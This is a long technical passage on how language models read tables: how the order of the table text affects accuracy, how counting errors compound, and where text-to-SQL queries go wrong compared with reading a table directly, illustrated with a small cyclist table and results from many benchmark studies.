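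On the tallest tables, all three models scored 42 to 54 points higher when the text was written row by row. On the widest, they scored 35 to 59 points higher when it was written column by column. The wrong answers show why. With the widest tables written row by row, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on code chose a cell from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4%. With the tallest tables written column by column, it chose the correct column 77% of the time and the correct row 7%.

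So the models lost track of whichever dimension the text had broken up. Changing the order brought the columns back, so serialization had not simply removed them. Header placement also mattered. In a separate test on 16 table shapes, the score for column-by-column text was 36% with each header beside its values and 6% with all the headers listed at the start. In that last layout, the model has to count to the right header and then count the same number of columns.

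Another finding suggests that models can pick out columns in a table. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) hid the answer to a prediction task in one column of a CSV table with up to 60 columns. The model had to find that column and copy from it, and its score was perfect or nearly perfect at most table widths. This was easier than a single lookup because the prompt also contained rows with known answers, which showed which column to copy.

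*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined a model's internals as it read Markdown tables. It found features that respond to the separators of particular rows or columns and, on larger tables, representations of row and column number. The model therefore keeps some track of position while reading, but the experiment didn't test whether it can use this information to answer a question about, say, row 17.

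### Training and other ways to show the table

Ordinary text does contain the table structure a model needs to locate a value. Li and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and trained only a few extra tokens placed before the prompt. Accuracy on StructQA rose from 15.7% to 71.5%, above GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had no such training. Some of the gain must come from learning how to number rows and phrase answers, because the training questions used the same templates as the test. But the model could not have scored 71.5% without getting positions from the text.

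Their own solution adds a second description of the table. A small network treats each cell as a point and each row or column as a set of points, so reordering the table changes nothing. Its output goes into the language model together with the usual text. This raised Llama 3.1 8B to 78.0%. The researchers also tested it on Llama 2 7B with shuffled tables:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Original order | Shuffled |
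|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens, text only | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| Extra tokens, text and network | 59.1% | 43.5% |
| Whole model, text only | 62.0% | 42.9% |
| Whole model, text and network | 69.4% | 43.7% |

When the researchers trained the whole model, the network added seven points in the original order but less than one on shuffled tables, where it should help most. One reason may be that the language model still reads the text in its new order. The bottom three rows also seem to have hit a ceiling, since their scores differ by ten points before shuffling and by less than one afterwards. Stored answers that no longer match the renumbered rows would cause this.

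Training in *NeedleInATable* gave a different result. The researchers trained two models on 12,000 questions about cells, with step-by-step answers written by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.9% to 67.4% on WikiTableQuestions, but only from 6.2% to 8.4% on finding cells by number. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9.5% to 10.8% on finding cells by number, although it improved from 26% to 38% on small 8 × 8 tables. The models more likely learned to work through a table in steps than to find cells, since finding cells by number hardly improved overall. The researchers, however, take the gains on other benchmarks as evidence that finding cells is the basis of table understanding.

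Some of the training answers may also have been wrong. In an example printed in the paper, the question asks for the value in row 5, column 26. The written answer counts through the headers to column 26, "Core County", but then gives that header instead of the value below it, "Waterford".

Another approach is to supply the numbers, so that the model doesn't have to count. *TableLoRA* (2025) adds them inside the model. For a token in row i and column j, each layer computes:

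```
h = W0·x + B·A·x + Btab·(Erow(i) + Ecol(j))
```

Here x is the layer's input for that token, W0 holds the model's original weights, and B·A is a small trained correction. The last term adds learned codes for the row and column, so "Corvo" is marked as row 4, column 3. Tokens outside the table get the code for 0.

Row numbers can also be written into the text, as Singha and colleagues did when they tested text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Sui and colleagues used. Given a value, the model returned a correct row number 79% of the time with JSON and 83% with Python code that lists each column separately. Shuffling the rows lowered the JSON score by 7 points and the Python score by 45. Each row's number is right beside its values in JSON but not in the Python code, so the model probably counted down the list there, which gives the wrong number once the rows are out of order.

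## Why do models miscount rows?

A count depends on every row of the table, while a lookup needs only one, so a mistake on any row can change the count. Models that answer without written reasoning mostly don't go through the rows one by one, and they become unreliable at around ten items. Models that list the items in writing first do much better. Even so, the best models of early 2026 got a third of the counting questions wrong on spreadsheets with 22 to 152 rows of companies.

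### The steps of a count

To find how many riders in the cyclist table won more than three races, one visits each row, tests the condition, adds one to a tally if the row passes, and stops after the last row. Moreau, Rossi, Garnier and Lambert pass, so the answer is 4. One error at any step can change it:

| Step | Error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visit each row | Skip Rossi | 3 |
| | Visit Garnier twice | 5 |
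| Test the condition | Read "more than three" as "three or more", which lets in Peeters | 5 |
| Keep a tally | Forget to add one for Garnier | 3 |
| Stop at the end | Stop before Lambert | 3 |
| | Carry on into a row of totals, which shows 27 wins | 5 |

Some errors don't change the answer. A model that skips Bianchi, who won two races, still answers 4. If a model skips Rossi but wrongly counts Peeters, the two errors cancel out and it also answers 4.

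Ahsan and colleagues inspected answers from models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and found that errors in counts and sums were typically small and came from skipping a row or counting it twice.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model handles each row correctly with probability q, and an error on one row makes an error on another no more or less likely. The chance of getting through n rows without an error is then:

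```
P(no error) = q^n
```

| Rows | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

A model that handles 99% of rows correctly will make at least one error in most 200-row counts. To complete 95% of those counts without an error, it could make only about one mistake in every 3,900 rows.

The real share of right answers can be higher, because errors can cancel. If half of the errors at q = 0.99 add one to the count and half subtract one, the answer for 200 rows is right about 31% of the time, not 13%. But if nearly all the errors are skipped rows, few of them cancel.

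Errors also tend to cluster. A model that loses its place may skip ten consecutive rows. If errors still averaged two per 200 rows but always came in blocks of ten, about 82% of counts would contain no error, and the rest would be off by ten or more.

The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that q stays the same regardless of the table's length. In practice, each row becomes harder to handle as the text around it grows.

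### Estimating instead of counting

The formula describes a model that goes through the items one at a time. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models do this. They hid up to 20 short records, each giving a city's audit score, in essays of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens and asked how many records there were. Because the records were in ordinary prose, the test separates counting from the problems of reading a table. They ran it on 12 open models or pairs of models, with and without written reasoning.

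When models counted records without reasoning, their median accuracy in the shortest texts was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. To see why, the researchers examined the internals of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Just before these models gave a direct answer, the parts that retrieve records spread their attention over most of the records at once, which gives something closer to an estimate than a count. The noise in the models' internal states, relative to the difference between neighboring counts, was about eight times larger for counts of 8 to 10 than for 1 to 3.

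With reasoning, the models listed the records one by one, and their attention moved to the next record each time. The formula fits this behavior well if n is the number of records, q depends on text length, and there is a fixed extra chance of failure. The researchers fitted it to the median scores and then used it to predict the results for counts they had left out, with a typical error of 3.6 points. They note that a good fit doesn't prove that the errors are independent.

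The researchers also deliberately caused the models to skip records. For example, they copied a model's internal state at the sixth item in its list back to the fifth. The model usually went on to the seventh record, leaving out the sixth. This kind of skip occurred in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma. The models therefore keep track of their place internally, and an error in that tracking makes them skip a record.

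If a record is missing from the list, the models don't count it. When the researchers blanked out the models' internal representation of the original records but kept the finished list, accuracy didn't change. When they blanked out the list, accuracy fell from 97% to 1% for Qwen and from 70% to 15% for Gemma.

Direct answers can also go wrong after the counting is done. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models for the number of items in lists of 3 to 15, using greedy decoding. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B. In one set of results, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten but only 5% of lists of eleven. An equal risk of error on each item would make longer lists harder, but it would not explain such a sharp drop. The model often gave an even number for a list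 with an odd number of items.

When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was too low 99% of the time, so its errors would rarely cancel each other out. Most of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers were too high.

The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to read the true count from each language model's internal state. It recovered the right number in 85% to 96% of the cases the language model had answered wrongly. The language models therefore held much of the information needed for the right answer, and the errors arose when they turned it into a number. The models tested on list counting were all older open models, so these results don't show whether current models behave the same way.

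### Counts, sums and averages

Real questions about tables usually combine a count or a sum with a condition, and often with a second table. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested these combinations by adapting an earlier benchmark, TQA-Bench. Its questions fall into three groups:

| Group | Kinds of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Finding an entry, finding the top entry | Which horror movie has the highest budget? |
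| Aggregation | Count, sum, average | How many airlines land in Flint, Michigan? |
| Complex calculation | Subtraction, correlation | What is an airline's average arrival delay minus departure delay? |

TQA-Bench used tables of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models already struggled with smaller tables, so Wolff and Hulsebos cut the tables to between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. They also reworded unclear questions. For example, one question asked where the station with a given code was. The table gave both the station's county and its latitude and longitude, so they changed the question to ask for the county.

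The five models were GPT-4o mini and versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They were prompted to break the question down before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the tables grew, most clearly for averages and subtraction, and the more complex calculations were the hardest. GPT-4o mini was the best model overall and stayed fairly steady on most tasks, but its accuracy on counts fell from 70.56% at 1,000 tokens to 32.16% at 8,000.

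The simple formula predicts an even steeper drop, from 70.56% to about 6% (0.7056^8), if eight times as many tokens means eight times as many rows to get right. The actual drop could be smaller because errors cluster, because small counts are sometimes right by luck, or because the conditions leave only a few rows to count.

Wolff and Hulsebos then removed values, duplicated entries and reordered columns, all of which are common in practice. In the cyclist table, if Lambert's country is blank, a model can confirm only two French riders and should say that one country is unknown. If Garnier's row appears twice, there are four French rows but still three French riders. Moving the Country column doesn't change the answer. In the study, these changes lowered the accuracy of most of the models, which also often failed to point out that a value was missing or duplicated.

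These results depend on how the researchers scored the answers. TQA-Bench used multiple choice, which puts the right answer in the prompt. Free-form answers are more realistic but harder to score, because a model may write a paragraph when the reference answer is a single number. Two common scores measure how similar the model's answer is to the reference. SacreBLEU counts the word sequences they share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning.

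Neither BERTScore nor SacreBLEU is suited to checking a number. On a question about the population of a Canadian city, an answer giving the correct figure of 1,375 got a BERTScore of 0.83, and one giving 45,000 got 0.81. On a question about the age of a soccer team, SacreBLEU scored the wrong answer higher than the right one. Across 350 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped on both measures.

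They therefore used Qwen2.5-32B as a judge, giving it the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. It accepted 95.8% of the right answers and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score about 67%, a drop far too small to explain the 38-point fall in accuracy on counting questions. But the answers used to test the judge all came from simple lookups, so it may be less reliable on long calculations.

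### One useful row among many

Longer tables can cause errors even when a question needs only one row. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *TabularGSM* with school math problems from GSM8K, a widely used test. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers replaced the numbers with letters and put the values in a table row labeled "Janet". They added rows about other people and shuffled the table. A program checked that each converted problem still had the original answer.

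The easy version adds 10 rows and the medium version adds 20. The hard version also adds four irrelevant columns, such as heart rate. Each version contains the same 797 problems. These are some of the scores, with every value written beside its column name:

| Model | Original text | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 88.5% | 87.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
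| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% | 75.2% | 62.6% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% | 35.6% | 21.4% | 19.4% |

The arithmetic is the same in every column, so models lose accuracy because they have to find the numbers in a table. In a manual check, Tian and colleagues found four main causes of error: taking the wrong value, failing to look up a needed value, setting up the wrong equation, and miscalculating.

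In a separate test with Markdown tables, accuracy fell from 76% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 40% to 20% for Llama 3 8B as the number of added rows rose from 5 to 30. With values written beside column names, three Qwen3 models each lost 17 to 23 points between 20 and 25 added rows and ended with almost the same score. This sudden drop may have a technical cause, such as a limit on text length.

TabularGSM also shows how errors cluster. Qwen3-14B was right 75.7% of the time when asked for a single value from a hard table. Janet's problem needs four values. If errors on each value were independent, the model would find all four only 33% of the time, and would find two only 57% of the time. Yet it solved 69.8% of the full problems, probably because all the values are in the same row, so a model that finds the row can read the rest.

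A fourth set of problems has no valid answer, because a value is missing or two values contradict each other. The prompt included a warning that some problems might be unsolvable. GPT-4 recognized 74% of those with missing values but only 22% of those with contradictions, while DeepSeek-V3 recognized 85% and 68%. But the warning lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the solvable problems from 87% to 68%.

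Training helped, but not enough to make small models reliable. After training on about 6,000 problems generated the same way, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 19% to 37% on the hard tables. The study did not include 2026's frontier models.

### How far written reasoning helps

Written reasoning removes most counting errors in short texts. These are average scores from Shan and colleagues' test, for 1 to 20 records in texts of up to 20,000 tokens:

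| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |

Counting only the records in one category, which is closer to a conditional count, was harder for Gemma. Reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 32% to 96%, but Gemma's only from 30% to 62%.

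Longer texts lowered the scores again. When texts of up to 100,000 tokens were included, the average score with reasoning was 72.7% for Qwen3-32B and 87.6% for Gemma 4 31B. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B did worse with reasoning than without it, even when there was only one record to count. In 12 of 30 attempts, it reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens, usually while repeating itself.

Reasoning also helps on tables, but more errors remain. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 24 spreadsheets modeled on those of private equity funds. Each spreadsheet lists about 22 to 152 companies, grouped into three to nine funds. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy across all questions from 57.7% to 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%.

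Counting remained one of the weakest skills. The three best configurations (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning) answered 93.6% of simple lookups correctly but only 66.7% of counting questions. Across all ten configurations, counting accuracy was 41.7%. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that models have trouble seeing where one fund ends and the next begins, which would make them stop counting in the wrong place. Some of the spreadsheets also have rows of averages under each fund, which a model could mistake for companies.

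Each of these questions asks for a count for every fund, so the score understates accuracy on individual counts. If there are five funds and all five counts must be right, a score of 67% corresponds to about 92% accuracy on each count. The scoring sometimes accepted answers with one wrong count, so the true accuracy on each count may be lower.

The best models' scores diverged on the largest spreadsheet, which had 152 companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% on it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning both scored 55%. There were only 22 questions of all kinds, so the gap amounts to six answers.

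*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on large inputs. It gives them a long series of short texts, each with a date and a user, and asks questions such as how many are positive, so the model has to judge each text as well as count it. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91% at about 8,000 tokens to 62% at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 86% to 46%. These scores include partial credit for miscounts, and an answer that is off by one still earns 0.75 of a point.

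More reasoning doesn't always help on long inputs. GPT-5 nano did better with high reasoning effort than with low effort on short inputs, but effort made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every text in turn and ran out of space. In a sample of 2,400 of its responses, 56.3% gave no answer.

There is no single table size at which counting fails. The best of the open models tested count up to 20 clearly marked items almost reliably in 20,000 tokens of text, while stronger models miscount in irregular spreadsheets of a few dozen to 150 rows. None of these tests included the frontier models released in late 2026.

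The number of rows seems to affect accuracy more than the amount of text. *RADAR* (2025) compared tables with the same number of tokens but different shapes, and models that read the tables directly did worse on those with more rows. Models that could run code were about as accurate on larger tables as on smaller ones, because a program did the counting.

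## What goes wrong when the model writes a query instead of reading the table?

When a model uses a database to do the counting, errors come from how the model writes the query. The most common error is linking part of the question to the wrong column, value or table. The query then runs normally but returns a wrong answer. Querying works best on long, tidy tables, and reading the table directly works better when it is short or untidy.

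### A query that runs and returns the wrong number

To answer "How many races did French riders win?" from the cyclist table, a model has to decide that "French" refers to the Country column, that French riders are listed there as "France", and that the answer is the sum of the Wins column for those riders.

```
SELECT SUM(Wins)
FROM riders
WHERE Country = 'France';
```

The database checks all six rows, adds 4, 5 and 6, and returns 15.

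Now suppose someone typed "FRA" instead of "France" in Lambert's row. The same query returns 9. The database reports no error, and 9 is a believable number.

A person or a model reading the six rows would probably take "FRA" to mean France. The query compares text character by character, so it leaves Lambert out. Some systems show the model a few sample values from each column before it writes the query, but the sample may not include "FRA".

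Choosing the wrong operation can be just as hard to notice. If the model writes `COUNT(*)` instead of `SUM(Wins)`, the query returns 3 on the original table. The database reports an error only for mistakes such as `SUM(Victories)`, which names a column that doesn't exist.

### An audit of 637 wrong answers

Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, inspected every wrong answer from a simple text-to-SQL system on two benchmarks. The system gives a model the question, the table or schema, and a fixed set of worked examples, then runs the single query the model writes.

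TempTabQA-C contains questions about athletes' careers, such as how many medals the archer Darrell Pace won in his twenties. The system got 484 of the 1,958 questions wrong, or 25%. On 276 BIRD questions, chosen equally from three levels of difficulty, it got 153 wrong, or 55%.

| Where the query first went wrong | TempTabQA-C | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the question to the wrong data | 53.9% | 64.7% |
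| Choosing the wrong operation | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| Producing no usable query | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Very few of these failures would have caused an error message. One BIRD question asks for high schools in Monterey where more than 800 students get free or reduced-price meals. The query searched for "Monterey" in the City column when it should have searched by county. For another question, the query found the right school district but used an unnecessary table to do so. Operation errors include wrong date conditions, aggregates and rankings.

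A query can return the wrong answer if it doesn't match how the table stores a value. One version of Mitra and colleagues' system was asked how many international medals the swimmer Ilya Shymanovich won in the "European Championships (SC)" before 2019. The table stores that whole phrase as the tournament's name, but the system split it into a tournament, "European Championships", and a format, "SC". Its query returned 0 instead of the correct answer, 4.

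The audited system also returned 0 for this question, but the audit lists the cause as a wrong date condition. The paper acknowledges that such judgments can be subjective. The audit also labels each failure only by its earliest error. Linking comes before the choice of operation, so a query with both errors counts only as a linking error, which makes linking errors look somewhat more dominant than they are.

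It is also unclear which model wrote the audited queries. The paper's other experiments use GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores with the same system imply about 630 and 710 wrong answers on the 1,958 questions, well above 484.

If linking is the main problem, giving the model the links should help. Mitra and colleagues wrote rules that match words in the question to columns and values, then added the matches to the prompt, along with a short summary of the question's structure. With everything else unchanged, accuracy on TempTabQA-C rose by 3.85 points for GPT-5 nano and 2.80 for Llama. The effects on BIRD were smaller, and adding more detail lowered accuracy on TempTabQA-C.

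The rules may explain the small gains. One printed example is a question about the average number of test takers from Fresno schools that opened in 1980. The matches include the dates and even the number 1, but not "Fresno". They also point to only one table, although the number of test takers is in another.

### Several errors in one query

Most faulty queries contain more than one error. In *Why, Where, How*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied 549 wrong queries from NL2SQL-BUGs, a collection built on BIRD that labels the errors in each query. Of these queries, 439 had two or more errors, and the full set had 1,160.

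| Category | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Column | 29.3% | Returning Team instead of Country |
| Table | 21.3% | Using the wrong table or joining two tables incorrectly |
| Condition | 14.3% | Leaving out "after 2020" |
| Value | 11.4% | Looking for "French" instead of "France" |
| Function | 7.6% | Using COUNT instead of SUM |
| Clause | 7.2% | Leaving out grouping or sorting |
| Other | 9.0% | Using < instead of >, or leaving out DISTINCT |

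Column, table and value errors make up 62% of the total, close to the share of linking errors in the BIRD audit. The two sets of categories don't correspond exactly, though.

One question asks for the schools run by an administrator named Avetik Atoian, with their mailing zip codes. The query returned the zip codes but not the schools. It also looked for the first name in the column for the first administrator and the surname in the column for the second. These are separate mistakes, but a single bad choice can also lead to several error labels. A query that uses the wrong table will usually have the wrong columns too.

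Lee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the errors in each query. The model saw the question, the query, the schema and short definitions of 31 error types, but not the correct query. It gave the full set for only 16.2% of the queries:

| Errors in the query | Full set named correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 52.7% |
| Two | 8.8% |
| Three or more | 3.5% |

Opus 4.8 mostly named too few errors, listing 726 in total. The scoring is strict because every error type must match the label, even though one fault can often have more than one reasonable name. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to correct the queries with a single error, it fixed 63.6% of them, more than it labeled correctly. Telling it the error type raised this to about 73%. The researchers didn't repeat the test with newer Claude models.

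Smaller models repair far fewer queries. Qwen2.5-7B fixed 30.0% of queries with one error and 14.1% of those with three or more. Fixing one error doesn't help if another still changes the result.

### The same content as columns or as sentences

To compare reading with querying, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, prepared each table in two versions. One is an ordinary table. In the other, a program turned some of the columns into sentences and deleted the originals. Part of the cyclist table might become:

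| Rider | Year | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Garnier | 2021 | This French rider won 5 races for Corvo. |
| Lambert | 2022 | Riding for Borea, Lambert of France took 6 wins. |

GPT-4o chose which columns to convert and wrote the sentence templates, which the researchers corrected lightly. They used roughly 1,600 questions from BIRD and two other benchmarks to test both versions. GPT-4o also marked the answers, and its marks agreed with a person's in 96 of 100 cases.

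| Method | Ordinary table | Some columns as sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reading | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| A simple SQL system | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan, an SQL system using GPT-4o | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| Weaver, SQL and reading combined | 62.2% | 57.7% |

The SQL systems lost 30 to 45 points because the columns their queries needed were gone. For example, one question is which ten suppliers have the highest account balances. The query only has to sort the rows if there is a balance column, but it fails or returns the wrong suppliers when the balances are inside sentences.

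The test understates how well models can read tables. The prompt asked for the answer alone, "with no explanation", so GPT-4o couldn't work through the rows in writing, and doing so greatly improves counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, also did much better. Its scores, weighted by the number of questions, average about 69% on ordinary tables and 64% on those with sentences. It matched the SQL systems on ordinary tables just by reading. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well it writes queries.

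Long tables are still hard for models to read, though. On multi-step questions about ordinary tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% when the table had under 100 rows and 41% when it had more. Averaged over both versions of the tables, GPT-4o fell from 53% on short tables to 28% on long ones, while the simple SQL system fell only from 64% to 52%. In one example, the task was to find the ID of the youngest user in a table of hundreds of users. The query found the lowest age, but the models reading the table returned seemingly arbitrary IDs.

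Missing or unclear column names affect querying more than reading. On simple lookups, the SQL system scored 75% with clean BIRD tables but 20% with real-world tables whose headers were incomplete. GPT-4o, which read the tables directly, fell from 90% to 67%. The questions also differed between the two sets of tables, so the headers may not explain the whole drop.

Reading also lets a model fill gaps from context. In one table of taxi fares, the cell for rest-day evenings is blank because the weekday fare of 7 yuan applies. The models that read the table worked this out, but a query for that cell would return a blank.

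### Programs on scientific tables

In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found an even larger advantage for reading. Their 370 questions are about tables in research papers, mostly on AI. One asks which language is hardest for a particular speech model, and for which other models a different language is hardest. Answering it requires averaging several results for every language and model.

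DeepSeek-V3.2, without its thinking mode, scored 69.3% when it reasoned in words and 36.1% when it wrote Python programs. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest when reasoning in words, at 76.8% each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Wang and colleagues tested only with programs, scored 45.0%.

The test was unfair to calculation by program because the models received the tables as LaTeX source code, which mixes the values with formatting commands and can contain merged cells. A program had to turn this into a usable table before it could calculate anything, whereas a model reasoning in words could ignore the commands. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered the programs' scores. The gap might be much smaller if the tables were already in clean rows and columns.

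A clean table would not prevent every error. In 98 wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in words, these were the earliest serious errors:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the question or what the table's values mean | 73% |
| Miscalculating | 17% |
| Taking the wrong row, column or value | 7% |
| Losing track of an earlier result or condition | 3% |

Running code would prevent most of the miscalculations. But if a model misunderstands the question, its program will calculate the wrong thing. These shares count only the first serious error, so there may be more calculation errors than the table shows.

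### Writing queries to check TabFact statements

A small model did much better on TabFact when it learned to write queries. In *RePanda* (Chegini, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), the model checks a statement by writing one line of code in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The code returns "true" or "false".

| Model | Method | TabFact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, no extra training | Answer directly | 50.8% |
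| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, no extra training | Write a query | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, trained on TabFact | Answer directly | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, trained on TabFact | Write a query | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat (671 billion parameters), no extra training | Write a query | 82.6% |

Training gave the query-writing version a 16-point lead, but the two versions learned from different material. The query-writing version learned from about 88,000 queries written by DeepSeek-Chat, a model almost a hundred times larger, while the other version learned only to give the verdict.

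Writing queries may even have lowered the large model's score. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters and is probably the same model, scored 92.4% without queries in the *Table-R1* tests.

Crashes were a bigger problem here than in the audit of SQL queries. When a query failed to run, the system returned the error message to the model, which could try up to four times to fix the code. Without these repairs, the trained 7B model scored 78.0% instead of 84.1%.

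Some of the training queries probably gave the right verdict by luck. DeepSeek-Chat's first attempts matched the stored verdict for 79% of the statements. The researchers then gave it the correct verdict and let it revise the queries that didn't match, which raised the figure to 91%, but a revised query can match simply by reversing its result. Fixing queries that crashed raised the figure to 96%.

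In one of the paper's examples, the query checks only part of the statement. The statement is that Jean Behra was the only driver in the 1957 Formula One season to use the same constructor two races in a row. The corrected query checks whether Behra won two races in a row with BRM, but not whether any other driver did the same. The query returns "true", which matches the stored verdict, so it would pass the filter for the training set.

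Web tables like those in TabFact often need cleaning before a query can use them. In *ProgramTab*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a table that stores a football team's results as "w 27-20" or "l 10-16". A query for results equal to "w" would find no wins. Another table has a year column with entries such as "1931", "spring 1932" and "1933/34", which the database can't sort or subtract reliably.

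Guo and colleagues have the model write Python code to clean the table before it writes any SQL. For the football table, the code could be a single line:

```
df["won"] = df["result"].str.startswith("w")
```

This step adds a column showing whether the team won each game, so a simple query can count the wins. The full method also selects relevant columns, and the model reads the query's result before answering. With three models, the method beat the other prompting methods in the comparison on WikiTableQuestions and a set of 2,024 TabFact statements.

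Cleaning the table can also cause errors. To save space, the model sees only the ten rows that seem most relevant to the question, but its code has to work on every row. If an entry like "1933/34" appears only in the other rows, the code may crash on it or convert it wrongly.

### When each approach is more reliable

Mitra and colleagues also ran both approaches on the TempTabQA-C tables. In the results below, "direct" means the model reads the table and answers, and "reasoning" means it is also prompted to think step by step.

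| Questions | GPT-5 nano, direct | GPT-5 nano, SQL | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.6% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Medium | 61.5% | 63.3% | 56.6% | 67.7% | 64.9% |
| Hard | 55.2% | 60.6% | 42.6% | 51.6% | 49.8% |
| Small tables | 78.7% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| Large tables | 58.7% | 66.5% | 50.9% | 57.1% | 64.9% |

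Reading the table is clearly better for easy questions and small tables. For harder questions, writing SQL works better than answering directly, but Llama does slightly better when it reasons in writing than when it uses SQL. On large tables, SQL does better in every comparison.

Reading therefore works better when a table has a few dozen rows and the question is a lookup, or when the answer depends on free text, blanks or unclear headers. Reading is reliable for more kinds of questions when the model writes out its reasoning. Querying works better for counts, sums and rankings over more than about 100 rows, if the columns are clean.

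A model can't answer questions about a large database by reading all of it. On BIRD, GPT-5 nano answered at most 7% of questions correctly when it had to reply from the schema without running a query.

Querying and reading both work poorly on long, untidy tables. On tables of more than 100 rows with some columns turned into sentences, Zhang and colleagues' simple SQL system scored 41%, Weaver 35% and GPT-4o 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 40%. Cleaning the table before querying it makes the most sense here, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

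All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may read longer tables reliably, which would raise the table length at which querying becomes the better choice. They may also write better queries, but a good query still depends on knowing what the data contains. In the cyclist example, running `SELECT DISTINCT Country FROM riders` first would have shown both "France" and "FRA".

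## What does a single run at temperature zero hide?

Researchers who test models on tables often run each question once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This shows which answer the model ranks first, but not how much more likely that answer was than the next one. A model can score 100% while giving the right answer a probability of only 0.55 on every question. Even at temperature zero, answers can also change between runs or when the same table is formatted differently.

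### How temperature changes the probabilities

This formula turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities:

```
p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)
```

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The effect of T is easier to see in the ratio between two tokens:

```
p(a) / p(b) = exp((z(a) - z(b)) / T)
```

Halving the temperature squares this ratio, so a small lead grows quickly as T falls. Suppose someone asks which team Garnier rode for in the cyclist table, and at temperature 1 the model gives "Corvo" a probability of 0.55 and "Alto" 0.45:

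| Temperature | Corvo | Alto |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1, however small its lead. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats greedy decoding as a special case.

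### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Taking the likeliest token at every step doesn't always produce the likeliest answer. Suppose the question is again how many races the French riders won, where the right answer is 15. The model can either state a total immediately or list the riders first. These invented probabilities treat everything after the opening as a single choice:

| Opening | Probability | Total given | Probability after that opening | Probability of the whole answer |
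|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the total | 0.6 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | | 15 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| | | 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Lists the riders | 0.4 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| | | 9 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

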